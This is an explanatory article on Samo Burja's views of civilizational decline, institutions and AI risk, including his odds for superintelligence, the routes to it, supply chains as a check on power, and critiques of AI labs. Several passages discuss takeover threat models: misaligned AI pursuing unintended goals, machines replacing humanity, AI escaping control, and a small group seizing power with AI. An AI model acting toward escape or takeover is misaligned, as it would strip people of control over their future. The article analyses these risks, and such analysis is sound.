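# Samo Burja on AI existential risk and civilizational decline

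## Who Samo Burja is and the ideas behind his view of AI

Samo Burja is a Slovenian essayist and researcher who studies why some institutions and civilizations last and others collapse. He founded Bismarck Analysis, a San Francisco consulting firm, and writes about history, technology and political power. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 117*, an interview on societal decline, opens with the first lines of his website: "There has never been an immortal society. I work on figuring out why." Unlike many writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), who start with the technology, Burja starts with the society that would have to build it. He thinks that society is more likely to decay than to produce an AI far beyond human ability, though he also thinks AI is one of the things that could cause its collapse.

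Burja moved from Europe to the United States in 2014. From 2020 to 2023 he studied how institutions can last for centuries as a research fellow at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking. He is also a senior research fellow in political science at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that has supported high-impact technologies since 1987. He has chaired the editorial board of Palladium, a magazine about governance and the future of society, since 2024, according to *Samo Burja*, an October 2024 episode of the Manifold podcast.

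His firm is named after Otto von Bismarck, the first chancellor of unified Germany. Burja told the podcast From the New World that he greatly admires Bismarck (*Samo Burja Transcript*). The firm sells research to companies and publishes a paid newsletter, Bismarck Brief. Burja described its work in The Singularity's *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*, a 2026 podcast interview that is the main source for his views on AI. He thinks economics, political science and sociology have had disappointing results because nobody has yet found the right way to do the research. His own approach is to collect hundreds of case studies of companies and bureaucracies. He holds that organizations of every kind coordinate people and pass on knowledge in similar ways, so he uses the same tools to ask whether Apple is adapting to AI (he thinks not) and whether Singapore's trade ministry understands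 what is happening in the world. He studies AI companies the same way, asking who leads them, what those people believe and who has power over them.

### Institutions, players and founders

Burja calls an organization a functional institution if it does what it exists to do. In his essay *Functional Institutions are the Exception*, he argues that few organizations meet this standard. Within any one type of institution, a few outperform the others by orders of magnitude. The ones people see around them work well enough to persist, but that is a selection effect, because the worse ones have disappeared. He also argues that making a broken institution work is much harder than building a working one from scratch. One of his examples of success is Samsung, the Korean conglomerate, which he calls fairly functional in most of its divisions.

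A reader on the forum LessWrong liked the essay and believed many of its claims, but objected that it made bold statements in quick succession and supported them mostly with anecdotes and simple models. Burja partly agreed, replying that the essay was compressed and that readers needed the other pieces it linked to. But he defended the style by comparing it to mathematics, where the best proof is the simplest valid one, and complained that academic writers use displays of diligence that are easy to fake. The comparison is limited, because a simple argument can't establish how often institutions fail without some counting.

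Samsung is not, however, what Burja calls a live player. He dates this idea to 2017 and takes the image from games such as chess. A live player is a person or small group able to succeed at new things without a script. A dead player carries out moves worked out beforehand, usually its industry's best practice. Dead players can do very well. For example, a company that generates electricity with gas turbines follows a recipe, which it can adjust as long as conditions stay within the range where the recipe works. The difference between live and dead players shows when conditions move outside that range.

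Burja identifies live players by their track record of successful strategic pivots, preferably in unrelated fields. Attempts alone don't count, because most attempts at something new fail. He names Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as live players, and thinks there must be one at the AI company Anthropic because it adjusts course so often. A live player may do great harm, so the term isn't praise for anyone's character. The test's weakness is that it works backwards from success, and if enough ambitious people gamble, a few will win several times in a row by luck. Looking for success in very different fields reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Burja also concedes that newcomers have too little history to judge.

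Burja applies these ideas to history in *Great Founder Theory*, a book-length manuscript he offers free online. Palladium's *Digital Salon with Samo Burja* (2020) summarizes the theory as the claim that great founders make history through the institutions they create. This follows from his view of institutions. If working institutions are rare, and repairing a broken one is harder than starting again, a society's health depends heavily on the few people who can start them. The theory differs from the older idea that great men shape events by their own deeds, because founders have their influence through organizations that can keep operating after they leave.

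Burja uses the term "succession problem" for the difficulty of passing an institution to people who have both the power and the skill to run it. Bismarck's career is an example. He steered Prussia through wars and diplomatic crises into a unified German state, which lasted less than three decades after the emperor dismissed him in 1890. In an essay listed on Palladium's *Samo Burja* author page, Burja credits Botswana's political elite with handling succession prudently and so sparing the country troubles that might have wrecked it.

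The theory also affects how he thinks about technology. In another Palladium essay, from 2020, he argues that technology does not disrupt society by itself. A society adopts a technology by reorganizing itself around it, which requires functional institutions. On this view, a brilliant invention may have little effect in a decaying society.

### Knowledge that documents do not capture

In *Intellectual Dark Matter*, an excerpt from his book draft that first appeared on the Long Now Foundation's blog, Burja uses an analogy from astronomy to explain why a society with libraries and hard drives might still forget how to do something. Many galaxies would fly apart if they contained only the matter that telescopes can detect, so most physicists infer that there is more matter, unseen. Burja similarly argues that public, written knowledge is not enough to explain how institutions hold together,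 so there must be a great deal of knowledge that outsiders cannot see.

He divides it into three main forms: lost, proprietary and tacit. Lost knowledge is what people once had but no longer have. Proprietary knowledge is what its owners keep to themselves, such as trade secrets. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people cannot fully put into words, so they pass it on mostly by working alongside others. Burja also includes things that few people would call knowledge, such as private social networks and a founder's long-term plans.

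Chipmaking provides an example, although Burja brought it up in 2026 to make a different point. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits onto chips, and by his account the United States blocked their sale to China in 2018. He said that Chinese companies have since hired retired ASML engineers to help them build a replacement, and that SMIC, the leading chipmaker in mainland China, employs retired engineers from its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Some of the knowledge these engineers bring is presumably secret and some is tacit, but an outsider would struggle to say how much of each.

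That difficulty is general. If hidden knowledge is by definition hard to observe, it can explain any success. One LessWrong reader objected to Burja's use of an investment fund as a case, saying that intellectual dark matter is "exactly what we'd expect fraud to look like." The same reader partly answered the objection by noting that the fund was 20 years old, which made luck unlikely, and took money only from current and past employees and their families, which made fraud unlikely. So people can check such claims case by case, though it takes work. But a few good cases would not show that Burja is right to believe hidden knowledge outweighs visible knowledge across a whole society.

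The idea matters for civilizations because, according to a talk that the Foresight Institute released as a podcast, institutions and the systems of production they form store the knowledge required for their own renewal. When one of them fails, the knowledge that nobody wrote down can disappear with it, and the remaining manuals may not be enough for anyone to start again. This is the mechanism behind civilizational decline, which Burja uses to mean the decay of a society's institutions until it loses practical knowledge and abilities it once had. He doesn't regard decline as hopeless. One of his historical cases is late Zhou China, where thinkers recognized that their age was in decline and tried to recover the knowledge and practices that a flourishing civilization needs.

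### The Great Filter

For some years the banner on Burja's Twitter page was a drawing of the Great Filter. The term comes from the economist Robin Hanson, but it addresses an older puzzle, which is why nobody has seen a sign of another civilization in such a vast universe. Burja said in 2026 that if advanced life were common, telescopes should pick up stars enclosed to capture their energy, objects accelerating to near the speed of light, or at least transmissions, even encrypted ones that nobody on Earth could read. Instead, everything they show looks natural.

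Hanson listed the steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads among the stars, and asked which of them is so improbable that almost nothing gets past it. Burja names three candidates: life may rarely begin, intelligence may rarely arise where life exists, or intelligent life may build a technological civilization that then fails to sustain itself. Humanity has already passed the barrier, through extraordinary luck, if it is either of the first two, but has yet to face it if it is the third. The easier it looks for life to reach humanity's present stage, the worse humanity's prospects become, because something later on must be stopping everyone else.

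Burja called this "kind of" a central question for him, which makes sense because the third candidate is the subject of his life's work. He wants to know whether humanity is at the start of something like infinite growth or is a "blip on the radar". He is even more interested in whether people can do anything to bring about that growth.

It is less clear how much the empty sky supports his worry about decline. We can't tell from it where the barrier is. For decline to be the barrier, it would have to stop nearly every civilization, including those that collapse and try again a few thousand years later. That is a much stronger claim than that particular civilizations, such as Rome, have fallen. AI takeover also explains the empty sky rather poorly, at least if the machines go on to expand through space, because they would be as visible as their makers. Burja did not discuss either difficulty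 in the interview.

### The vocabulary of AI risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A collapse that killed billions would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants could rebuild. This distinction matters for reading Burja because, when he describes decline, he often imagines later people looking back on the ruins.

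Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Burja uses "singularity" to mean both the point when a civilization attains superintelligence and the growth that follows. He took the word from the title of the show that interviewed him. He gives the present civilization about a 30 percent chance of reaching that point.

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving the design of AI, with each version speeding up the next. A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence too quick for society to react. The first can happen without the second, though people often confuse them because recursive self-improvement is the usual explanation for a fast takeoff. If each better version of an AI needs new power plants and chip factories before it can run, AI could be improving itself but progress would be only as fast as their construction.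 The host of the 2026 interview described the older fear, in which a small team finds the right algorithm, runs it on a computer in a basement and sets off an intelligence explosion before the public has noticed. Burja associates that picture with the early work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue at length that superintelligence could destroy humanity.

### Effective altruism, and the sources for his views

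Many readers of Yudkowsky's arguments came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Burja told The Singularity that he had liked the movement, taken part in small ways and spoken at a conference he did not name. He still admires many of its aims. But he thinks its members assume without question that people who share their explicit moral philosophy are therefore good people, much as he says converts to Christianity once did. He says any sufficiently intelligent person can profess a moral philosophy convincingly. A group that judges character this way will trust the wrong insiders and, worse in his view, fail to trust the right outsiders. He has a similar reservation about Anthropic, a company he otherwise calls very admirable.

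Burja has published few essays on AI risk. Palladium lists 14 pieces under his name between May 2019 and May 2024, and none has a title about AI risk, though his conversations with the musician Grimes and the Slovenian band Laibach touch on AI. Most of what he has said about AI risk comes from interviews, where he thinks aloud, often in answer to a host's framing. His percentages are spoken guesses, and he has not shown a calculation behind them.

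Burja also has money at stake in the AI boom. His firm sells analysis of the industries that supply AI companies, and in the 2026 interview he recommended several businesses in those industries, including ASML, the German optics maker Carl Zeiss and the French energy company TotalEnergies. When the host asked about his own holdings, Burja said that they "pretty much track" the firm's favorable conclusions, and pointed listeners to Bismarck Brief. The host was promoting an investment fund built around the same boom. These interests are a reason for caution about Burja's claim that demand for chips, turbines and natural gas will keep growing, but they give him much less incentive to predict that civilization will probably collapse.

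## Why he thinks decline is likelier than superintelligence

Burja told The Singularity that he put the odds at "something like" 30 percent that the present civilization is the one that reaches the singularity, and about 70 percent that it isn't. He said the outcome is "down to us", so he doesn't regard decline as fated. The figures are guesses, and he gave no deadline for either outcome.

To illustrate the 70 percent, he imagined people 2,000 or 5,000 years from now marveling that early 21st-century North America burned rocks for energy and yet was building data centers. Had it built five times as many, they say, a superintelligence would have answered all its questions. Shortly afterwards he added that he was also counting the possibility that people misuse early AI so badly that civilization ends, leaving either a civilization of machines or none at all. The 70 percent is therefore a sum:

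70 percent = decline without an AI catastrophe + AI catastrophe

Burja did not divide the 70 percent between AI catastrophe and other kinds of decline. A 5 percent chance of AI catastrophe and a 65 percent chance of other decline would fit what he said, and so would 40 and 30 percent. His estimate therefore doesn't give a probability of AI doom. Neither does his 30 percent chance of reaching superintelligence, because a civilization could reach it and then lose control of it.

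Much of the 70 percent may not be existential risk in the strict sense, which requires a permanent loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilizational risk, treats the length of a collapse separately from the chance of recovery, so a collapse can be very long and still recoverable. The people in Burja's story have recovered enough to look down on combustion engines and to know what a superintelligence could have done for their ancestors. For them the collapse was a delay of some thousands of years, whereas permanent replacement by machines would rule out recovery.

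### Missing technologies and fragile records

Earlier civilizations deteriorated politically, economically and socially until they lost part of their knowledge, and Burja thinks some of the same forces are at work now. He sees signs of them in technologies that people could have built but didn't. He says no law of physics ruled out a civilization that runs on nuclear power, or kept people from building reusable rockets like SpaceX's Starship 40 or 50 years ago. AI is advancing, but in other ways he considers present society as stagnant as Bronze Age Egypt, possibly for the same reasons.

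These examples are weaker evidence than his argument needs. Physics is not the only constraint on building a rocket, and he doesn't show that the engineers of the 1970s could have built Starship at an acceptable price. Choosing not to build something is also different from forgetting how. The examples do support a narrower worry, that a society can leave a valuable technology undeveloped for decades. He has this worry about AI too, saying it is "still so easy for us to step away from it."

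Burja thinks it is far from certain that society can preserve practical engineering skill, much of which is tacit. Far more is documented than in the past, but he considers documentation fragile too. A censor in 1500 who wanted to destroy a book had to smash presses and confiscate copies, and would still have missed some in private collections. Someone who wanted to destroy every copy of a PDF on internet-connected computers could do a more thorough job without entering anyone's home. Even if human hackers can't get into those computers, he says, a government with Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, or its successor will. He calls such knowledge "intensely correlated", meaning that a single event can reach all the copies even though they are stored in many places.

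Simple arithmetic shows why correlation matters. Suppose a document exists in ten copies, each with a one-in-ten chance of disappearing over some period. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. But if there is also a 1 percent chance of a single event that destroys every copy, the risk of losing them all is at least 1 percent. A thousand more copies of the same kind won't reduce that risk, but a few on paper, or on computers that are never connected to a network, would.

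Burja's other example is weaker. He says the world is arguably one solar flare away from losing its hard drives. A severe solar storm can damage satellites and power grids, but the magnetic disturbance at ground level is far too small to wipe a disk. A long blackout would make the drives unreadable only until the power returned.

His two worries are also in some tension. If the most important knowledge is tacit, losing every PDF would do less damage than it seems as long as the engineers survive, though losing both at once would be far worse.

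### "The End of Industrial Society"

Burja had described a mechanism for decline five years earlier, in Palladium's *The End of Industrial Society* (2021). He argues that every civilization rests on a core of social technologies, meaning intentionally designed ways for people to work together. He admits that no one can say for certain what that core is today, but considers the Industrial Revolution the leading candidate. It grew out of older habits of experiment and trust. Britain's Royal Society gave high status to people who tested claims by experiment, and Protestants trusted fellow believers they had never met, so partners could trade across oceans by informal agreement. That trade helped cities become centers of production, and factories then organized workers almost like armies.

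In his account, industrial society used up the trust and truthfulness it started with, and professionalism and "science by committee" took their place. In one field after another, the founding generation failed to pass on its understanding, and its successors inherited only "a knowledge of levers and buttons". When industry declined, its workers could not return to the old rural society, which no longer existed. Many people moved into white-collar jobs that he considers dysfunctional, though the change appeared to be upward mobility. He therefore uses "post-industrial" literally, for a society that has lost its industry and has nothing to replace it.

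Production then slowly decays, followed by advanced technology. Rich countries rely on imports from places that are still industrial. China eventually has the same troubles and moves production elsewhere, until the new suppliers exhaust themselves too. Then machines wear out and nobody can replace them. Burja thinks people would probably keep cars but not modern computer chips, whose production is highly centralized. To show how narrow a supply chain can be, he cites a 1993 explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan that removed over 90 percent of the world's supply of an epoxy needed for memory chips. The shortages lasted for years.

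He argues that official figures would hide the decline. Wealth could shrink by 1 percent a year for a century while gross domestic product (GDP) appeared to grow by 2 percent a year. By the end, real wealth would be about 37 percent of its starting level, while the official measure would have risen sevenfold. His precedent is the Soviet Union, which reported solid growth through 30 years of stagnation. American economists revised their Soviet GDP figures only after the country had collapsed.

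This is the least convincing part of the essay. People can count tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and years of life, and a 20-fold error would be hard to hide in all of them. Burja himself expects ordinary people to notice falling life spans. Wealth and GDP can still diverge for a while without deception, because a country can keep up its yearly output by running down its roads and machines. A smaller discrepancy would be easier to believe and could still do a lot of harm.

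He presents all this as a possible scenario and gives it no probability. In the essay, he mentions AI only in a list of "emerging technologies" that other people associate with a new industrial revolution.

### Whether past collapses are a guide

Past collapses are a better guide to the present if they had a common cause. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) reports little agreement on what causes them or whether they share a mechanism. Some scholars think several independent causes combine, while others prefer a single one. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, for example, argues that added complexity brings a society diminishing returns. Data are often scarce, and interpretations often depend on the author's judgment of which events mattered. Burja's theory has the same problem. Civilizations have fallen, but to show that the same forces are at work today, he would need to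 specify them precisely enough for others to check them against societies that lasted.

Because civilization is now global, knowledge has more places in which to survive. If Americans forget how to make a turbine, South Koreans may still know. But countries also depend on each other for parts they can't make, as the epoxy shortage showed, and there is no separate civilization to preserve what this one loses. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) offers a way to study this by modeling global dangers as a network and separating those that arise by themselves from those that other dangers trigger. A model like that could make Burja's worry easier to test, though this one starts from experts' opinions about how likely each danger is. His estimate depends on whether civilization falls before superintelligence arrives, so even a proof that every civilization falls would not settle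 it.

### AI as archive and as attacker

AI might preserve some of the knowledge that Burja worries will be lost. A model trained on a large part of the written record can explain a procedure to a novice, and people can keep copies of open-source models on their own computers. AI can also learn skills that nobody has fully written down. People learn to drive mostly by practice, and Burja says self-driving cars sometimes do more difficult things than chatbots do. But a stored model is useless without chips and electricity, and in his scenario modern chips are among the things a declining society loses. If AI does the work of engineers, fewer people may have reason to learn it.

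His claim about AI opening everyone's computers became more topical on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps data secret and lets a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. The weaknesses had always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and don't affect the new US post-quantum standards, which experts designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

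This supports Burja in one respect, since it shows that systems with different owners in different countries can share a hidden flaw that AI can find. It doesn't show that whoever has the best AI can now enter any computer. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the standards or said whether the findings break or merely weaken them. Being able to read files also doesn't mean being able to erase them. A flaw in digital signatures would come closest to what he fears, because an attacker who could forge signatures might disguise destructive software as a routine update.

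The assurance deserves weight. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that US agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies told the government promptly and are withholding their methods, which gives defenders time. But "immediate" doesn't rule out a later threat, and the companies warned that labs outside the US are also doing research. The move to new standards also creates new shared points of failure. In separate work, Anthropic found theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, though independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical.

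The outlook for cyberattacks more broadly is similarly mixed. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). But their letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), also says that AI is giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years. Whether hospitals and water companies install the fixes depends on how well those institutions function, which is Burja's subject.

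### Why he still favors the AI build-out

Burja favors the AI boom even though he thinks decline is likelier than superintelligence. He told The Singularity that most of the futures in which civilization does well include something like a real AI revolution, and that he thinks it has started. The host asked whether it makes sense to aim for those futures even if they are less likely than not, and Burja said he thought so. If civilization declines instead, in his view, there will have been a "civilizational bubble" and not just an AI bubble, since scientific work and other long-term investments will come to nothing too.

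That reasoning suits an investor, who can profit only in futures where markets survive. It is less complete as advice to a society, which can also fund things that would help in the other 70 percent of futures, such as offline archives and training for engineers. A society also has to consider the chance that the build-out leads to an AI catastrophe.

Burja also thinks the build-out could make decline less likely. Data centers need chips, the most advanced chips need ASML's machines, and those machines need extremely smooth mirrors from Germany. The data centers also need more electricity than the grid can provide, so companies are ordering gas turbines from South Korea and the United States. Steel and cement are further down the chain. He expects AI to need at least a hundred times as much computing power, far more than the fivefold increase in his story about the future. He says demand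 on that scale could possibly "restart the engine of industrial society".

The mechanism is that manufactured goods cost less per unit when more of them are made. If designing a car and building its factory costs a billion dollars, that adds $200,000 to the cost of each car in a run of 5,000, but only $200 in a run of 5 million. Burja explains the high price of sports cars this way, though he doesn't give these figures. He thinks large orders for turbines and precision mirrors would also make them cheaper, and other industries would then find uses for them. *Samo Burja on Growth, Energy, and AI* (Jaffee and Burja, 2026) also discusses AI as a demand shock that spreads through energy, manufacturing and construction. Burja cites Taiwan as early evidence, believing its growth had just reached 10 percent, and predicts that even the Netherlands might see such growth. He concedes that carbon emissions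 will probably rise at first, but thinks that using more energy will make clean sources affordable.

Burja expects the data center build-out to raise natural gas prices in Europe and China, which would hurt other factories there. He also suspects that the rest of the economy is in an undeclared recession, and he expects investors to sell companies outside the AI boom. Some of the growth may therefore come at the expense of other industries. The argument also requires AI to keep needing much more hardware, but in an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Live Players*, he said there was no guarantee that adding computing power would continue to work.

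The idea of a restart is also hard to reconcile with his 2021 Palladium essay, where he argued that technical innovation alone cannot cure post-industrial decline. He called for new social technologies, starting with a new basis for friendship and a kind of truthfulness compatible with political loyalty. Turbine orders provide neither, and he didn't address the difference in the 2026 interview. The two positions are closer if people recover practical knowledge by building things. He says, for instance, that China is gaining the expertise to design completely new types of reactor by building so many nuclear plants. By the same logic, the AI boom would preserve industrial skills, but mostly in places that still have them, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

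## How he expects superintelligence to arrive, and which AI dangers he accepts

Burja has another reason to favor the build-out. If superintelligence needs a huge amount of hardware, many people have to cooperate to build it, so a small group can't easily build it alone and use it against everyone else. His view of AI's dangers therefore depends heavily on how he expects superintelligence to arrive.

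### Three routes

In a 2026 interview on the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, Burja and his interviewer, Nevin Freeman, discussed three routes to superintelligence. The oldest idea is the "brain in a box", in which an AI in a basement improves itself until it is superintelligent. Freeman said this now seems "so, so wrong" compared with what has happened. Burja was less dismissive, replying that Anthropic "kind of believes" a version of it and later naming a condition that would make it more likely.

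He calls Anthropic's version a "brain in a data center". It is recursive self-improvement on a much bigger computer. On this view, a giant data center already has roughly the computing power it needs but lacks good enough code. Automated AI researchers would write that code, discover new architectures (basic designs for AI systems), and generate synthetic training data to make up for the limited supply of human data.

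The third route is scaling. Burja thinks the actions of several companies show that they are betting on it, "regardless of what they say". SpaceX, which has acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, wants data centers in orbit, and Google and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, are open to the idea. He sees little reason to put computers in orbit or on the moon unless AI needs many more orders of magnitude of computing power. A hummingbird and Concorde both fly, he argues, but supersonic flight takes far more energy, and superintelligence may likewise need far more resources than a brain does.

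Actions are imperfect evidence of belief. Burja notes that orbital computing was a convenient story for SpaceX to tell before its stock market listing. His test also suggests that Anthropic believes in scaling. Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, an outtake from a long profile of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes Anthropic as one of the most aggressive scalers at the frontier, and Burja mentions that it gets computing power from SpaceX. The second and third routes are compatible, because automated researchers need computers to run on and to test their ideas.

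### What a hundredfold increase would take

Burja expects scaling to need at least a hundredfold increase in computing power. He can imagine present civilization managing the first tenfold increase, but for the second he thinks one has to assume things like orbital data centers, fusion power, or robots that pour cement and place steel bars for the factories that make the gas turbines.

Rough arithmetic shows why. A one-gigawatt data center uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. A hundred times as much computing on the same chips would take 100 gigawatts, around a fifth of average US electricity use. If new chips did ten times as much work per unit of electricity, it would take only 10 gigawatts, which is still a vast project but one that could be built on Earth.

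Burja didn't say whether he meant a hundredfold increase for one AI system or for the whole industry. If all the world's AI data centers drew 30 gigawatts, a hundredfold increase at constant efficiency would take 3,000 gigawatts, which is close to the world's electricity consumption. Orbit makes more sense if he meant the whole industry. A hundredfold increase for one system doesn't require a hundred times as many factories, because a developer could train it for longer or give it a larger share of existing chips.

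### Why he calls scaling "pro-human"

Burja calls the scaling hypothesis "the most pro-human one" because it "means you kind of need the whole industrial stack of our civilization". Anthropic needs chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes, and TSMC needs ASML's machines. The US government has power over ASML and has used it to block sales of those machines to China. At each step, someone can refuse to sell, delay an order or attach conditions.

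He thinks any complex supply chain spreads power in this way. The companies and governments along it all need something from the public, and the many people who make their decisions have families and friends. He expects this to create "some push to benevolence". He compares the build-out to the building of the Egyptian pyramids, which he says also offered the workers a share in the afterlife.

The argument works best against a small group that wants to seize power in secret. It applies much less to misaligned AI, because every company in the chain could behave well and the resulting system could still pursue goals that nobody intended. The suppliers also have more power over future chips than over those already running in a data center, and they make money by selling. Burja compares Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a central banker who can punish bad actors by refusing to approve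 their deals, but he jokes that Huang's mandate is to increase demand for Nvidia's chips "as much as humanly possible". Someone with that mandate is unlikely to stop a reckless customer who pays.

Burja considers scaling pro-human because it needs so many people. But he thinks the second tenfold increase might need robots to do basic construction work. As scaling continues, it may therefore depend less on the human cooperation that makes him like it.

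### Secrets and access

Burja thinks competition provides another check. People often move between AI companies, so a company's secrets spread at least to the rest of the industry. He expects that a lab would find it "very difficult to hide" systems far beyond those the public could use. Because companies need the public's goodwill, rivalry also gives them a reason to compete on safety and concern for the public.

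Burja isn't sure that rivalry speeds up AI development, though many people who worry about AI think it does. He thinks a single company led by a live player could go about as fast as several rivals, because it could plan better and avoid the waste of competition, and nobody could restrain it.

His claim about secrecy fits Silicon Valley better than other places. Freeman pointed out that quantitative hedge funds train their own AI models on market data, rarely discuss them, and make departing employees wait before joining a competitor. Burja agreed that another center of AI research might overtake Silicon Valley. He added that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had stayed in London partly to keep its advantage, because its researchers had few other AI employers nearby.

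He also thinks wide access to AI constrains governments. If consumers have some access to AI, and large companies have what he calls "coding super intelligence", a government or political faction with a powerful model has less of an advantage. He thinks wide access would also make it harder for an AI company to sell only to the government and then use its AI to take the government over.

But companies have already begun to restrict access. Freeman took Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model as the first public sign that a powerful enough AI "will be kept from me". Burja noted that Fable, the version Anthropic released, doesn't give AI researchers the best help the model could provide, though he could see the safety reasons. Restricting help with AI research matters especially if the second route is right, because the company with the best automated researchers could use them to extend its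 lead.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are mixed evidence for Burja's view. The companies found them with models the public couldn't use. But the two rivals found them separately, so neither had the discovery to itself, which is roughly what he would predict.

### His exception

Burja acknowledges that the supply chain gives much less protection if AI can improve greatly without new hardware. If researchers move beyond the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, and get improvements of 10, 20 or 50 times without custom chips, a "singularity in a basement" becomes more likely, and it would give a few individuals extraordinary power.

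These numbers are large compared with the hundredfold increase he thinks scaling needs. If a 50-fold improvement let the same chips do 50 times as much useful work, developers would need only twice as much hardware to reach that increase. With two separate tenfold improvements, they would need no extra hardware.

A literal basement would still be unlikely. If a system needed 100 gigawatts, a 50-fold improvement would reduce that to two gigawatts, enough to power a very large data center. Those who already own one would be best placed to benefit from such a leap. The exception therefore makes the second route more likely than the first, and the danger would come from a well-known company whose progress suddenly stopped depending on its suppliers.

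### The dangers he accepts

When Burja counts AI catastrophe among the ways civilization might fail, he mainly means people misusing early AI. He thinks too few people consider "truly devastating industrial accidents" on a massive scale. He didn't give an example, but one might be a shared fault in AI systems that run power grids in many countries. He also imagines a war in which someone uses AI to destroy "a key pillar of modern society", forcing people to start again.

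Burja also accepts that machines might replace humanity. He says many in Silicon Valley are excited about going beyond human limits, and a small minority want a "morally superior being" to take humanity's place. He dislikes that idea and thinks people are much better than the misanthropes believe. He suspects their pessimism is left over from the First World War. He still thinks such beliefs help predict behavior, because ideas like these led people to found AI companies. In his view, anyone who sees those companies only as a plot to make money will predict their actions badly.

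Another danger is the mental state of whoever builds superintelligence first. Burja says that someone who believed they were "making a god" and deciding the future of the universe would probably not stay sane, even if they were benevolent in most circumstances. He includes himself in this judgment. He links the danger to the basement scenario, where one person or a small group has great power and little outside restraint.

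Burja raised the last danger when Freeman asked what was beautiful or fragile about civilization. He praised the freedom to live "the life of the mind" and warned that it could disappear if people turned the chatbot in their pocket "from our servant to our jailer". He thinks the threat to freedom of thought is mostly political. This complicates his case for wide access. Chatbots give citizens some of the power that governments have, but he says they also give the companies that run them a vast amount of data on how people interact with AI. A government that gained control of those companies could use the same chatbots for surveillance and censorship.

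### "Everyone thinks they're the good people"

Burja describes Anthropic's plan as racing to the front, then slowing down and making sure the self-improving AI is safe. He summarizes its thesis as saying that if good people don't build AI, bad people will. He answers that "everyone thinks they're the good people".

The industry's history partly supports this. Burja says OpenAI began with Sam Altman and Musk joining forces in almost an "anyone-but-Demis Hassabis" alliance against the head of DeepMind. Amodei then started what Burja calls the "not-Sam Altman company". Both times, the founders trusted themselves more than the people already in front, and the race gained another competitor.

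Anthropic's case rests partly on its influence over other labs, not only on its founders' virtue. According to Dubach, the company's safety mission began with the idea of a lab that would lead its rivals to raise their standards, and its founding thesis treats frontier capability as the reason safeguards are necessary. If powerful AI is coming anyway, a lab with a leading model can show that safeguards are practical and make it embarrassing for others to do without them. This requires Anthropic only to be somewhat more careful than the company that would otherwise be in its place. Dubach cautions that similar safety frameworks at rival labs don't prove Anthropic's influence, because the labs also face the same pressure from regulators.

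Amodei writes openly about the danger. In his 20,000-word essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, he writes that it is "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough for the power it is about to receive. The essay covers AI that escapes control, bioterrorism and authoritarian takeovers, a list that overlaps with Burja's.

Anthropic has also asked for outside checks. Freeman read out news that the company was pressing Congress for mandatory safety tests, and that Amodei wanted third-party audits of the largest models and wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments. In August 2026 Amodei defended the company's approach to regulation in a long post on X, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Rules like these partly answer Burja, because with outside audits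 the public doesn't have to rely on a company's opinion of itself, but only if they become law and Anthropic can't weaken them when they become inconvenient.

Burja likes competition between AI labs because it leaves very little that any one company can do unilaterally, but this also makes it hard for one company to slow down. If several labs are close together, the one that slows down falls behind. Anthropic's plan, as he describes it, needs either a large lead, which would remove the check he values, or an agreement that binds every lab.

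### What he said in 2024, and what changed

Burja had already criticized a similar plan for a whole country. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, wrote the 165-page essay series *Situational Awareness*. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that Aschenbrenner considered artificial general intelligence "strikingly plausible" by 2027, with superintelligence soon after. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, summarized Aschenbrenner's plan in a September 2024 episode with Burja. The United States would hold China back, tighten security, bring the government and the AI labs together, and use its lead to make AI safe. It would then offer China a share of the benefits.

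Burja criticized the plan's last step first. He thought China would not believe the offer, because the United States had let Germany and Japan rebuild after the Second World War only when it needed them against the Soviet Union, and it had no such reason to be generous to China. He then asked who the "we" solving alignment would be, and doubted that government committees would understand the problem, "assuming that is a coherent problem". He also argued that securing American technology against China would mean securing it against American citizens, with censorship to suppress leaks and a partnership between companies and government that nobody could restrain.

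His alternative was for the United States to compete with China economically and negotiate over shares of the world economy. He wanted more electricity, a zone where companies could build chip factories without the usual regulations, and a public agency for AI research in which effective altruists held no more than half the posts. He opposed an arms race because each side would fear what the other might be doing out of sight. He noted that one reason American scientists built the atomic bomb so quickly was that they overestimated Germany's progress.

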